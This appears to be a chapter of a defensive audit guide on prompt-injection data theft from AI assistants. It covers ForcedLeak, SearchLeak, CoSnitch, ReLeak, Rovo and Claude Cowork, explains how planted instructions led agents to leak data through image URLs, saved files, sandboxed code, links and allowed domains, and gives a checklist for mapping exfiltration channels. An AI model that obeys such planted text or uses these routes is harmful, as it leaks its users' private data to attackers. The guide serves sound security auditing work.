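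Researchers at Noma Security planted instructions in the form's Description field. *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the field accepted 42,000 characters, enough for a long essay. Nothing happened until an employee asked Agentforce an ordinary question about the new lead. The agent then retrieved the entry and carried out the planted instructions along with the employee's request. In the demonstration, it collected the email addresses of other leads and put them in the web address of an image.

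Salesforce allowed such requests only to domains on an allow list, but one domain on the list had expired. The Hacker News (2025) reported that anyone could have bought it for as little as $5. Salesforce would still have allowed requests that sent the data to the new owner.

An auditor could have found the opening by asking who writes the leads. Strangers write the Description field, so the label is "anyone can", even though only staff can open the database and the inventory would list it as the company's own data.

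Salesforce took back the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for the agents' output. This blocked that route for leaking data, but outsiders could still submit text through the form. In April 2026, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) described another Agentforce flaw, which also began with a public lead form but leaked records by email. It also described a Microsoft Copilot flaw in which a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and internal websites, could make Copilot email customer data to an attacker. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) credits both discoveries to Capsule Security. Both companies patched their products. An auditor who had crossed the form off the list of inputs after the first fix would have missed the second flaw, so an input should stay on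 the list as long as outsiders can write to it.

### SearchLeak and the genuine link

A web address can carry text as well as the location of a page. Search engines put the search term in the address, which lets people share a link to the results. Microsoft 365 Copilot's search page also accepted a query from the address, but Copilot treated the query as a request to carry out.

*SearchLeak*, published by the security firm Varonis on June 15, 2026, describes how an attacker could use a link to steal data through Copilot. The attacker writes a request into the link and sends it by email or chat. When the victim clicks, Copilot carries out the request with the victim's own access to mail, calendar and company files. The victim types nothing and might see Copilot working for a moment. The demonstration took only the subject line of an email, which it sent out through an image request, but services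 often put login codes in subject lines, and a code can stay valid for several minutes.

The link led to a real Microsoft address, so a filter that checks a site's reputation would have let it through, as The Next Web points out. People who check where a link goes before clicking would have found nothing wrong either.

EchoLeak's email reached the model as retrieved material, but SearchLeak's instructions arrived in place of the user's own request. Even a model that applied its role tags perfectly would have followed SearchLeak's instructions, because they were wrongly tagged as the user's.

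Other assistants were also open to attacks that began with a link. Reprompt, the earlier attack on the personal version of Copilot, was one such attack, and Varonis reported it to Microsoft in August 2025. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (August 2026) describes another, on Rovo, the assistant made by the software company Atlassian. Customers can connect Rovo to more than 50 other platforms, and they cannot fully uninstall it. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

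You can check for this opening by typing a harmless question into the assistant's web page and looking at the address bar. If your words appear there, a link may be able to carry a request. If they don't, the entry should read "unknown", because some assistants accept text from a link without showing it in the address bar.

### CoSnitch and the planted memory

CoSnitch, a set of flaws in the personal version of Copilot, had two openings, and the first was again a link. An ordinary link could fill in a request, but the user still had to press Enter. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an undocumented setting in the address that made Copilot run the request as soon as the page loaded. The researchers learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a request couldn't run automatically. The request could search the victim's connected Gmail, Drive, Calendar and OneDrive, and it continued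 even if the victim closed the tab at once.

Varonis advises users to read any request that a link has filled in before it runs. That advice is sensible when the assistant waits for confirmation, but here it didn't. Connecting fewer services to Copilot would have protected the victim better, since the request could reach only what Copilot could reach.

The second opening was text on a web page, hidden from readers, and it needed no special link. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the page, Copilot followed the hidden text and wrote the attacker's instruction into its memory of the user, then returned a normal-looking summary. The instruction was then present in every later conversation, where it could bias answers or, in one of the researchers' examples, make Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless.

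Changing the password or signing out did not remove the planted memory. United Nations University advises that the only reliable way to clear such entries is to review and reset the memory settings by hand. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported that Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. The fix may not have deleted existing memories, so anyone who used Copilot to summarise web pages before it was made should read through Copilot's memory page.

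Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a separate group of Copilot flaws, similar to CoSnitch and since patched, that combined lasting memory with data theft. In the audit, a memory feature counts as both a private data source, because it holds private information, and an untrusted input, because outsiders may have written some of its contents.

| Case | Opening | Reported to the maker | Repaired | Known abuse |
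|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Public web form | July 28, 2025 | September 8, 2025 | No public statement found |
| SearchLeak | Genuine Microsoft link | Date not given | By June 15, 2026 | None, according to Microsoft |
| CoSnitch | Link that ran a request, and a web page that wrote to memory | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 | None seen by Varonis |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks. Varonis notes that the change to Copilot's memory produced no log entry that security software would flag, and that the outgoing requests looked like Copilot's normal visits to web pages. Such attacks could have gone unnoticed. CoSnitch also remained unfixed for about eight months after Microsoft learned of it, so an auditor should assume that current products have some flaws that someone knows about but that haven't been fixed.

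### Why reading the content does not settle it

Finding nothing odd in a few emails or web pages doesn't show that the source is safe, partly because people and models may not receive the same text.

Authors can hide text from people by making it white on a white background, shrinking it to almost nothing, or placing it in a comment or description that the browser doesn't display. PDFs and office files allow similar tricks, and an image can contain writing too faint for a person to notice. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, and around 70% were in parts of the page that browsers don't show. In the main crawl, more than half of the instructions placed by site operators were in headers, which are technical information that a server sends ahead of the page and don't appear even in the page's source code.

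Copying everything on a page into a plain text editor reveals white or tiny text, so it is a reasonable check on a document that already seems suspicious. It won't reveal headers or comments, and some hidden messages use invisible characters. Hidden text doesn't prove an attack. Some site owners use it to ask AI systems not to copy their work, and *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examines how software projects on GitHub use it to coordinate their own agents.

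A website can also send AI visitors a different page. Assistants often identify themselves by name when they request a page, and the server can use that name to choose what to send. In October 2025 the security firm SPLX showed that this takes only one server rule. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how an attacker could use this to steal data. The site detects an AI agent and sends it a page with planted instructions, which also tell it to finish the original task. The user sees the completed task and, if they later open the page to check, sees the harmless version.

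Popular sites rarely seem to send AI visitors text that people don't see. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) compared what 4,705 popular sites sent to a normal browser with what they sent to visitors that gave the names of AI products. It repeated the browser visits to measure how much each page changed on its own. Only four sites had text addressed to AI systems that was missing from the browser's copy. On three of them, the text was a harmless-looking note on a documentation page. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave AI visitors a page with a bank's sponsored copy, which neither people nor Google's search crawler received.

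The result is reassuring about well-known sites, but anyone can set up a new site and send its address to the intended victim. The measurement also covered only one week, and a site can change its reply at any time.

Outsiders can also hide instructions by encrypting them. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) reported in August that researchers got encrypted instructions past an assistant's safety checks, and the assistant then decrypted them with its own tools.

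Even visible text can be hard to judge. The EchoLeak email, for example, read like a note on office procedure. Khodayari and colleagues searched using 3,963 known phrases, so they would have missed an email like that. An auditor who looks for strange wording will find the clumsy attempts but can miss those that read like ordinary messages.

The label is still needed even if you tell the assistant to be careful. Chen and colleagues tested six models on files that websites publish for AI readers, some of which tell the model how to describe the company. With every model, answers were more likely to follow such an instruction when it was kept in the file, and a standing order to treat retrieved text as untrusted did not remove the effect. These instructions were mostly self-promotion, and the models were fairly small, so a commercial assistant may be better at resisting instructions to steal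 data. But a user who puts a warning in the settings can't tell whether it will work on the next message.

### When a label is wrong

"Known people can" is wrong when an attacker takes over one of their accounts. A criminal who gets into a client's mailbox can write from the right address and continue a real conversation about a real invoice. Mail filters that check whether the sender's address is genuine will pass the message. A colleague might notice an odd tone and phone the client, but an assistant summarising the week's mail probably won't.

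The label should include the number of accounts that can write to the source, because an attacker could try to get in through any of them. A folder with sixty members gives an attacker sixty accounts to try. Removing people who have left the project takes five minutes and makes the label more accurate. Membership lists also leave out people whose material arrives indirectly. A trusted client may forward a PDF from a supplier the auditor has never heard of, so an attachment should get the label of whoever wrote it. If nobody knows who wrote it, the label should be "anyone can".

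Copying is the usual way outsiders' text gets into a folder that only you can write to. For example, a bookkeeper might ask an assistant to research accounting software and save one of the web pages to a notes folder. The file lists the bookkeeper as its owner, and nothing in the folder shows that a stranger wrote the text. When another assistant searches the notes a month later, it may retrieve an instruction from that page. Summaries written by an assistant are less risky than whole pages, but they can also contain such instructions, as can meeting notes, downloaded templates and emails saved as files.

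The simplest rule is that text keeps the label of the least trusted person who wrote any part of it, no matter who saved it. Copying the text doesn't change its label, but rewriting the point in your own words does. People who take many notes can keep outside material in a separate folder that the assistant can't open. The rule also covers files the assistant saves. In ChatGPT Work, later sessions can open files from earlier ones, so a page downloaded for one job can reach another job that never uses the web.

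An auditor who confuses reading with writing may wrongly label a source "anyone can". Everyone can read a firm's website, but if only two employees can edit it and it has no comments, the right label is "known people can". This mistake is less dangerous than the others because it only adds work, but if every source is labelled "anyone can", the list no longer helps the auditor decide what to look at first. The auditor can then divide a source, for example by separating a staff folder from a folder that clients upload to. This only works if the connector can keep the assistant out of one of the folders.

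The finished list needs one more column, for what has to happen before the assistant reads the text. ForcedLeak required a routine question from an employee, SearchLeak a click, and CoSnitch's second opening a request to summarise a page. An input that the assistant reads on a schedule requires nothing from the user at all. For the bookkeeper whose ChatGPT Work row appears in the inventory, part of the list might look like this:

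| Input | Label | Who can write | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail (office) | Anyone | Any sender | A question that the message seems to match |
| Google Drive, client folder | Known people | Bookkeeper and six clients | A question about that client |
| Google Drive, notes folder | Anyone | Contains saved web pages | Any search of the notes |
| Files from earlier Work sessions | Anyone | Unknown, some came from the web | A task that opens the old files |
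| Memory | Anyone | Unknown | Nothing, memory is on |
| Links that open ChatGPT | Anyone | Unknown | A click |

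## Finding every way data can leave

In EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and SearchLeak, the data left in a request for an image rather than through a more obvious channel such as email. The list of outbound channels therefore has to include every feature that contacts an outside server, even one meant only to fetch something.

### What a request gives away

To load a web page or a picture, a program sends a server the full address of what it wants. Here is an invented address, with an ending reserved for examples:

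`https://pictures.example/logo.png?x=northgate-offer-412000`

The first part names the server, and `logo.png` names the file. The text after the question mark is extra information that the server can use or ignore. Websites normally use this space for things like search terms and page numbers, but here it holds the price a firm plans to offer for a business called Northgate. Whoever runs the server will find a line like this in its log:

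`14:02:11 GET /logo.png?x=northgate-offer-412000`

The server can reply with a blank image or an error even if it has no picture called logo.png, because the request has already delivered the price. The padlock in the browser's address bar doesn't prevent this, since encryption only stops other people from reading the request on its way to the attacker. Servers commonly accept addresses of several thousand characters, enough for a page of text, and an assistant can make many requests.

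GET, the word in the log line, is the web's standard command for fetching something. In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb points out that the path of a GET request carries information outward, even though a tool limited to these requests looks harmless because it can't submit forms or change files. "Read-only" describes what the tool can change, but the auditor also needs to know who receives its requests. When an assistant reads a Gmail message, its request goes to Google, which already holds the mail, but when it reads a web page, its request goes to whoever runs that site, which could be anyone.

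### The channels to check

The checks below test whether a feature exists, not whether a planted instruction could misuse it, which later testing covers. Run them separately for each row of the inventory, because two versions of one product can differ. For example, ChatGPT's Chat and Work differ in whether their code can connect to the internet. Use a made-up sentence instead of real data, and a second email address of your own as the outsider. If you don't have a website, a little-known public page, such as a local club's, will do.

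| Channel | How data can leave | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sent mail | In the message, subject line or attachment, including replies and forwards | Ask the assistant to email a test sentence to your second address, then to your main one. Note whether it asks first. |
| Posts and tickets | In a chat message, issue report or support reply that outsiders can read | List the connectors that can post, and who can read each place they post to. |
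| Edits to shared documents | In the text or a comment, which outside members can read and may also receive by email | Share a test file with your second address and ask the assistant to add a comment. |
| Invitations | In the title or notes of an event | Ask for an event with your second address as a guest. See whether an invitation arrives. |
| Saved files | In a web address inside the file, which a program may contact when it opens or scans the file | Ask for a short document containing a link to your website. See whether the link is in the saved file. |
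| Web fetches | In the address of a page the assistant opens, or in a form it fills in | Give it the address of a little-known page and ask what the page says. Repeat with web search switched off. |
| Search queries | In the search terms, or in an address that the search tool opens | Ask it to search for that page's full address. If it describes the page, the tool may be opening addresses. |
| Images loaded in an answer | In the image's address | Ask it to display your website's logo from its web address. See whether the logo appears. |
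| Links the user clicks | In the link's address | Ask for a link to your website with "?test" added at the end. Hover over the link to see whether the word is there. |
| Code with network access | In anything the code sends | Ask it to run code that fetches your home page and reports the title. Copy any list of permitted addresses from the settings. |
| Share links | In a conversation or file that others can open | Share a harmless chat and open the link in a private browser window. Find the page that lists your existing links. |
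| Published pages | On a website or small app that the assistant puts online | Look for a "Publish" or "Deploy" button. Open a test page in a private window. |

Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, and the app displays the formatted result. Willison calls stealing data through an image's address "Markdown exfiltration", a useful term to search for alongside a product's name. ChatGPT's app fetched these images automatically when researchers tested it in mid-2026, according to Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page*.

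Old share links need checking as well as new ones. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* notes that anyone with the address of a shared ChatGPT conversation may be able to view it. A link someone made for a colleague last spring can still work for anyone who finds it in a forwarded email.

Each channel then gets one of four entries. "Open" means the check worked. "Absent" means this version has no such feature, or the user has not connected the service it needs. "Blocked" means the feature exists but a setting, filter or promise from the maker is supposed to stop data from leaving through it. "Unknown" covers everything else. "Blocked" is separate from "absent" because data can still leave through a blocked channel if, for example, a filter fails.

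### ReLeak

Cato AI Labs discovered both ReLeak and, under its earlier name of Aim Labs, EchoLeak. The three attack chains that Simonovich disclosed on December 3, 2026 all began as EchoLeak had, with an unopened email that Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieved and whose instructions it followed. They differed in how the data got out, and Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, connects each route to an ability that Copilot had gained.

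In the first chain, Copilot put confidential text in an image's address, and the user's browser loaded the image as part of the answer. Microsoft's Bing service then fetched the image from the attacker's server, which passed the text to the attacker as part of the address. EchoLeak had used a Microsoft Teams service in the same way. SearchLeak had also used a similar Bing route, but it needed a click from the victim.

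The second chain leaked data through a file. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them to the company's cloud storage. The planted instructions made it save a document containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and when they processed this one, they contacted the address. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian news article, that in tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the document, so a user who watched Copilot only during the conversation would not have seen the leak.

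The third chain used Copilot's ability to write and run programs in a sandbox, a sealed-off area. According to Antipov, Microsoft had guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave such a sandbox. The researchers got around this restriction, and their code sent data straight to an outside server.

An auditor could have found the first two exits by asking Copilot for a picture and a document, then listed them under "images loaded in an answer" and "saved files". The third is harder to record correctly. The code check would have failed and the documentation would have explained why, so a reasonable person would have written "absent". The correct entry was "blocked", because Copilot could run code and only Microsoft's isolation kept that code off the network.

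Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between July 29 and August 20, 2026. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on September 17, the file flaw on November 11 and the image flaw on November 15, so the image flaw remained unfixed for at least twelve weeks after Microsoft learned of it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site BleepingComputer, gives the same dates for the fixes. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. Cato knew of no real attacks that used these flaws.

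The next chain may take less time to find. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers had AI agents write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, and attackers can use agents in the same way. Images, files and code should therefore stay on the list, marked "blocked" with the date of the repair.

### Tools that only fetch

Web search and page reading can leak data, although people often treat them as safe because neither seems to send anything. Notion, an app for notes and shared documents, added AI agents with version 3.0 in September 2025. One day after the release, Willison described an attack by Abi Raghuram that began with a PDF containing white text on a white background. When a user asked the agent to summarise the PDF, the agent followed the hidden instructions, took names and revenue figures from a client list and put them into a web address on the attacker's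 server. It then gave that address to its web search tool.

An ordinary search query goes to a search company, where an attacker can't normally read it. Notion's tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so it could deliver the client list directly to an attacker. The check under "search queries" would have revealed this. Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses, but he wrote too soon after the release to record a fix. Notion users should run the check themselves and treat the channel as open if the tool describes the page.

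Anthropic designed Claude's web fetch tool to prevent this kind of theft. The tool could open an address only if the user had typed it or Claude's search tool had returned it. A planted instruction to build a new address out of private data would therefore fail even if the model followed it, because the rule was enforced outside the model. Willison (2026) writes in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that this design had impressed him until Ayush Paul found a hole in it.

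Claude could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a website for an imaginary coffee shop with a page of links, one for each letter of the alphabet, and each link led to another page of the same kind. Text on the site, shown only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, said that they had to find their user's profile by following the links letter by letter. Claude knew the user's details from its memory of past conversations and spelled them out by choosing links. Paul could read these choices in the site's log, and he obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

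In this attack, Claude only chose among addresses that the attacker had written, but those choices were enough to leak data. If a page offers ten links, each visit can reveal one digit, so six visits can reveal a six-digit login code. An assistant that can follow links from a stranger's page can therefore leak short secrets even if it can't add anything to an address.

The correct entry for this tool under "web fetches" was "blocked", with a note of Anthropic's rule about addresses. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. Claude can still choose which search results to open, so an attacker whose pages appear in those results could in principle learn something from the choice, though this would be far harder to arrange.

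Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, had a simpler fault. PromptArmor, a security firm that tests AI products, reported in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* that Rovo would open any web address it had built itself. In the demonstration, a user uploaded a guide found online and asked Rovo to organise some work tickets. Hidden text in the guide made Rovo add data from tickets and internal documents to an attacker's web address and open it without asking for approval. The user got sensible suggestions for the tickets, and anyone who reopened the chat later would see no sign of the theft.

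The attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation, because that switch removed Rovo's ability to search but left the tool that opened the results. An administrator who relied on the setting's name would have recorded the web as "absent". The check for web fetches therefore has a second part, in which the auditor switches search off and again asks the assistant to open a page. This takes a minute and would have shown that the route was still open.

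PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on May 23, 2026. More than two months later, Atlassian had only assigned a case number and thanked PromptArmor, so PromptArmor published its findings while Rovo was still vulnerable. Atlassian had fixed RovoBlast, the attack that began with a link, but that was a different flaw. Rovo could also display outside images in its answers, so anyone auditing it should review that row too and not mark either channel as closed without a fresh check.

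### Mail to the user's own inbox

Makers of assistants often require approval before an agent sends mail. In Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with a user's Microsoft account, Microsoft made a seemingly reasonable exception for messages that go only to the user. In May 2026, Willison described how researchers had used this exception to steal files.

The planted instructions made the agent email the user an image hosted on the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the image's address. Nothing left the company when the agent sent the message, since it went from the user's account to the user's own inbox. The data left when the user opened the email and the mail program requested the image from the attacker's server.

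The stolen data could be as short as a link. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a sign-in. If the image's address contained one, the attacker could download the whole file. Limiting the length of addresses would therefore have given little protection, because the length of a link doesn't depend on the size of the file.

An auditor would have found this path by combining two rows of the table, "sent mail" and "images loaded in an answer". The mail check includes a second message to your own main address because some assistants treat mail to that address differently. If that message arrives without a request for approval, the next thing to check is how your mail program handles images. In Gmail on the web, the setting is under Settings > General > Images. If "Always display external images" is selected, opening such a message completes the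 leak. Willison's note did not mention a fix, so a Copilot Cowork user should record the channel as open until a check or a statement from Microsoft shows otherwise.

The same reasoning applies wherever an assistant can leave something for its user to open later. A private calendar entry, a direct message to oneself or a document in a personal folder is internal only if the program that displays it makes no outside connections. The contents of ReLeak's saved file got out even though the file was in the company's own storage.

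### Who else can receive data at an allowed address

An allow list helps with most of these problems because it keeps an assistant from contacting an attacker's address, but data can still leave through an approved one. Claude Cowork, for example, could send web traffic only to a short list of addresses, which included Anthropic's own because the product could not work without it.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, that data can leak through an approved address. Anthropic lets customers upload files to its servers and identifies each customer by an access key. The attacker planted instructions containing their own key, and Claude used it to upload the victim's files to the attacker's account, where the attacker could download them. Every request complied with the rule allowing only approved addresses because it went to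 Anthropic, even though the files ended up in another customer's account.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had already described a similar route in 2025, when Claude's code tool first gained network access, and PromptArmor called the weakness known but unresolved. Anthropic has since repaired it in Cowork. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), a checkpoint inside Cowork's sealed environment now accepts only the access code issued for the current session, so a stranger's access code no longer works. The article concludes that approving an address grants access to every function available there.

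An auditor would have found the channel under "code with network access", but only by copying the list of addresses and asking who else could receive data sent to each one. If outsiders can open accounts at the same service, data sent there may reach them too. Pluto Security, another security firm, found that the default list in Cowork's Team and Enterprise plans also included GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store files. Cowork might restrict what it does on GitHub, so this doesn't prove that data could leave that way, but the entry should be "blocked" or "unknown" until someone has checked.

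Some approved services forward requests elsewhere, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak and Bing did in ReLeak. An approved address can also change owner, as one did in ForcedLeak after it expired. The worst example is the browser in Antigravity, Google's tool for programmers. In November 2025 Willison pointed out that its default allow list included webhook.site, a public service where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. Programmers use it for testing, but a thief could also use it to collect stolen data.

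You should also find out which features the allow list applies to. Pluto Security found that Cowork's web search bypassed the network restrictions, so a list that limited code did not limit searches. According to PromptArmor, administrators have been able since May 29, 2026 to use the allow list to control which sites Cowork may fetch when it processes search results. Before that date, an audit entry of "web: allow list only" would have been wrong. An auditor who writes it today should confirm that an administrator has set the option.

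Users can't see every list that matters. In October 2026, Parameter Labs described an attack that began with a ChatGPT share link. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, explains that ChatGPT can build small interactive pages and display them in a frame meant to isolate them from the user's account. The researchers escaped the frame through a fault in a mathematics keyboard. OpenAI still allowed scripts from only a few sites, but one was YouTube, and the researchers made YouTube return a script of their own. If another signed-in user opened the share link, the script could read that person's private data, send it out in an image's address, and act on the person's behalf.

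This attack didn't trick a language model, so better resistance to planted instructions would not have stopped it. The check for images would have identified how the data left. The attack began with a link, which belongs on the list of untrusted inputs. But no check in the table would have revealed the faulty keyboard or the permission for YouTube. The "share links" row covers what users reveal when they share their own conversations, but in this case the victim only had to open someone else's. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability and paid the researchers $5,000.

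### Channels that ask first

Some channels work only after the user clicks "Allow". The list should mark these in a separate column but still count them as open. According to InfoQ, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, approved about 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people miss dangerous ones.

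A controlled study that Willison discusses gives better evidence. Partway through a session, the organisers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which software judges each action instead of the user, would have blocked 89% of these commands. For someone who approves dozens of requests a day, an automatic check may well be safer than relying on their own attention.

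Auto mode also did well against planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it with 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. This result is much stronger than those from older tests of filters, and it raises the question of whether listing exits is still worthwhile. Willison would like more independent confirmation, citing the example of an instruction to install an ordinary-looking software package that itself steals the data. The test also covered a programming tool, so it provides little evidence about an assistant in somebody's mailbox.

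The ways data can leave matter even if a model recognises every planted instruction. In a further test, Anthropic's testers sent an employee a deceptive message, and the employee passed its instructions on to Claude Code as a normal request. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude fetched the access keys for a cloud account and sent them to an outside address, as instructed. The request came from the real user, so there was no text from a stranger to detect. Only a limit on which files Claude could open or where it could send data would have stopped the theft. Anthropic writes that any defence based on probability will sometimes miss an attack, and it has put most of its engineering effort into limits on access and sending. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT similarly restricts outbound requests.

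### Writing up the list

For the bookkeeper's ChatGPT Work row, the finished list might look like this:

| Channel | Entry | Asks first | Who could receive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent mail | Open | Yes | Anyone with an email address |
| Posts and tickets | Absent, no such connector | – | – |
| Edits to shared documents | Unknown | Unknown | Six clients who share the Drive folder |
| Invitations | Absent, no calendar connected | – | – |
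| Saved files | Open | No | Any site, if a program contacts a link in the file |
| Web fetches | Open | No | Any site the browser can load |
| Search queries | Unknown | No | The search company, perhaps other sites |
| Images loaded in an answer | Open | No | Any site that hosts an image |
| Links the user clicks | Open | The click itself | Any site |
| Code with network access | Open | No | Apparently any address |
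| Share links | Open, two old links found | The user creates them | Anyone with the link |
| Published pages | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly anyone |

The bookkeeper had set Gmail to ask before sending, which covers only one channel. At least four others can send data to a stranger's server without asking, so the row was less safe than the bookkeeper had thought.

The fourth column matters most when a channel looks internal. Entries like "my own inbox", "our Notion" or "Anthropic's server" give only the data's first destination. The entry should name the people who could read the data after that, including anyone whose server a program might contact when displaying the result.

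Some channels appear only when one program displays what another created. A file saved by ChatGPT may be harmless in ChatGPT but contact an outside address when a different program previews it, so it is worth following one test document, one test email and one test calendar event from the assistant to every program that will display them, including those on your phone.

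## Tracing complete paths and ranking them

By this point the auditor has three lists for each assistant: private data sources, untrusted inputs and outbound channels. A path combines one entry from each list, all open to the assistant in the same session, so the number of candidate paths is a product:

`candidate paths = private data sources × untrusted inputs × outbound channels`

The bookkeeper's ChatGPT Work row has six private data sources: the mailbox, the client folder, the notes folder, the signed-in tax portal, files from earlier sessions, and memory. It has seven untrusted inputs, which are the six in the partial list plus web pages. It has ten outbound channels, of which seven are open and three are unknown and therefore counted as open. That gives 6 × 7 × 10 = 420 candidate paths.

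Nobody needs to examine all 420 paths one by one, but the count is useful for showing the effect of adding a connector or closing a channel. If the bookkeeper connects a calendar, every list grows by one, because the calendar holds private appointments, strangers can send invitations to it, and the assistant can use it to invite guests. The count rises to 7 × 8 × 11 = 616, an increase of 196 candidate paths, because each new item combines with everything on the other lists. Closing one of the ten channels in the original setup removes only 42 of the 420 paths, and the count reaches zero only when one list is empty.

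Path counts are comparable only for the same row before and after a change, and only if the lists are divided the same way. Splitting Google Drive into three folders, for example, raises the count without changing the risk. An assistant with 420 paths is not 420 times as likely to leak as an assistant with one, since many of the paths begin with the same hostile email, and a single path from a public web form to the payroll file may be worse than all 420.

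You can shorten the list to a workable length by grouping entries that behave alike, such as all the channels that can reach any website without the user's approval. You can then write each remaining path as a sentence that names who writes the text, what the assistant reads and who receives it, such as "A stranger's email makes ChatGPT put a password-reset link into an image address, and the stranger's server logs the link." If you can't finish the sentence, the path may not be complete. The bookkeeper can't finish it for share links because only the user creates them, so the bookkeeper removes those 42 candidates from the list and notes the reason.

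Data can also leak by accident without any untrusted input, and those cases need their own lines. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check stopped the attempt.

### Connectors that complete a path

One connector can add an entry to each of the three lists. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* sorts the abilities of common connectors this way. The table below condenses some of its entries, and the last column shows how the definition of a path applies to each.

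| Connector | Private data | Outsiders' text | Actions | A path on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Contracts, passwords, legal letters | Messages, subject lines, attachments | Send, forward | Yes, if it can send |
| Calendar | Attendees, agendas, attached documents | Titles and notes in invitations | Create and change events | Yes, if outsiders attend the event |
| SharePoint | Internal sites, departmental files | Guests' uploads | Create sharing links, invite people | Yes |
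| Slack | Internal channels, direct messages | Channels shared with other organisations | Send messages | Yes, if it can post in a shared channel |
| Jira (task and ticket tracking) | Security tickets, customer complaints | Tickets from a customer portal | Add comments | Yes, if customers see the comments |
| Notion | Plans, meeting notes | Guests' pages, imported web pages | Create and change pages | Yes, if a guest can read the page |
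| Salesforce | Customer details, contract terms | Web forms, customers' emails | Create and change records | Usually not, since the records stay inside |

The Salesforce row needs an exit from somewhere else, which in ForcedLeak was an image in the agent's answer.

Two connectors can also complete a path that neither would complete alone. In PromptArmor's example, an assistant can read a company's internal articles in Confluence, a wiki, and can read and answer customers' tickets in Zendesk, a support desk. The wiki connector has no way to send anything out, and the support-desk connector can't open the articles. With both connected, a customer can file a ticket whose text makes the assistant look up a confidential article and paste it into the reply. Whoever approved the wiki connector may have checked it carefully and found nothing wrong. (The support desk is probably not safe alone either.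 If the assistant can open every ticket, one customer's ticket could draw out another customer's details.)

The assistant's built-in features count as well. PromptArmor notes that web search and browsing can supply both an untrusted input and an outbound channel before anyone has connected anything. The first private source you connect then completes a path, even if it is read-only. An audit of a new connector should therefore check which part the session still lacks.

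### Paths that cross sessions

Some people use one session for email and another for web research, expecting this to keep untrusted web pages away from their email. The separation fails if both sessions share a memory or a folder.

A shared store can carry instructions from the research session to the mail session, for example in a web page saved to the notes folder. It can also carry data the other way, if the mail session saves a client's details to memory and the research session sends them to a website, even though it has no connectors. Ayush Paul's coffee-shop site got its visitors' details from Claude's memory this way.

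To trace these paths, list every place each session can write to and, for each place, every session that can read it. Draw an arrow from each writer to each reader, then combine the two sessions' lists and look for paths that run in the arrow's direction. The sessions can belong to different products. For example, Claude may save a file in a Drive folder that ChatGPT later searches.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing unusual to notice at either point. In MINJA, an experiment the survey covers, attackers using only ordinary queries planted false entries in an agent's memory in 98.2% of attempts, though planting an entry does not by itself steal data. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent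 security*, reported that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, with attacks on memory among the methods used.

Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests threats that persist across sessions. A vendor's good test score is therefore probably weak evidence that these paths are safe, and the auditor has to trace them by hand.

### The Rule of Two

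The lethal trifecta covers theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other harm, using three properties that an agent may have within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means making a lasting change, such as deleting a file, paying a bill or editing a customer record. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in a session. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the agent needs some other reliable check.

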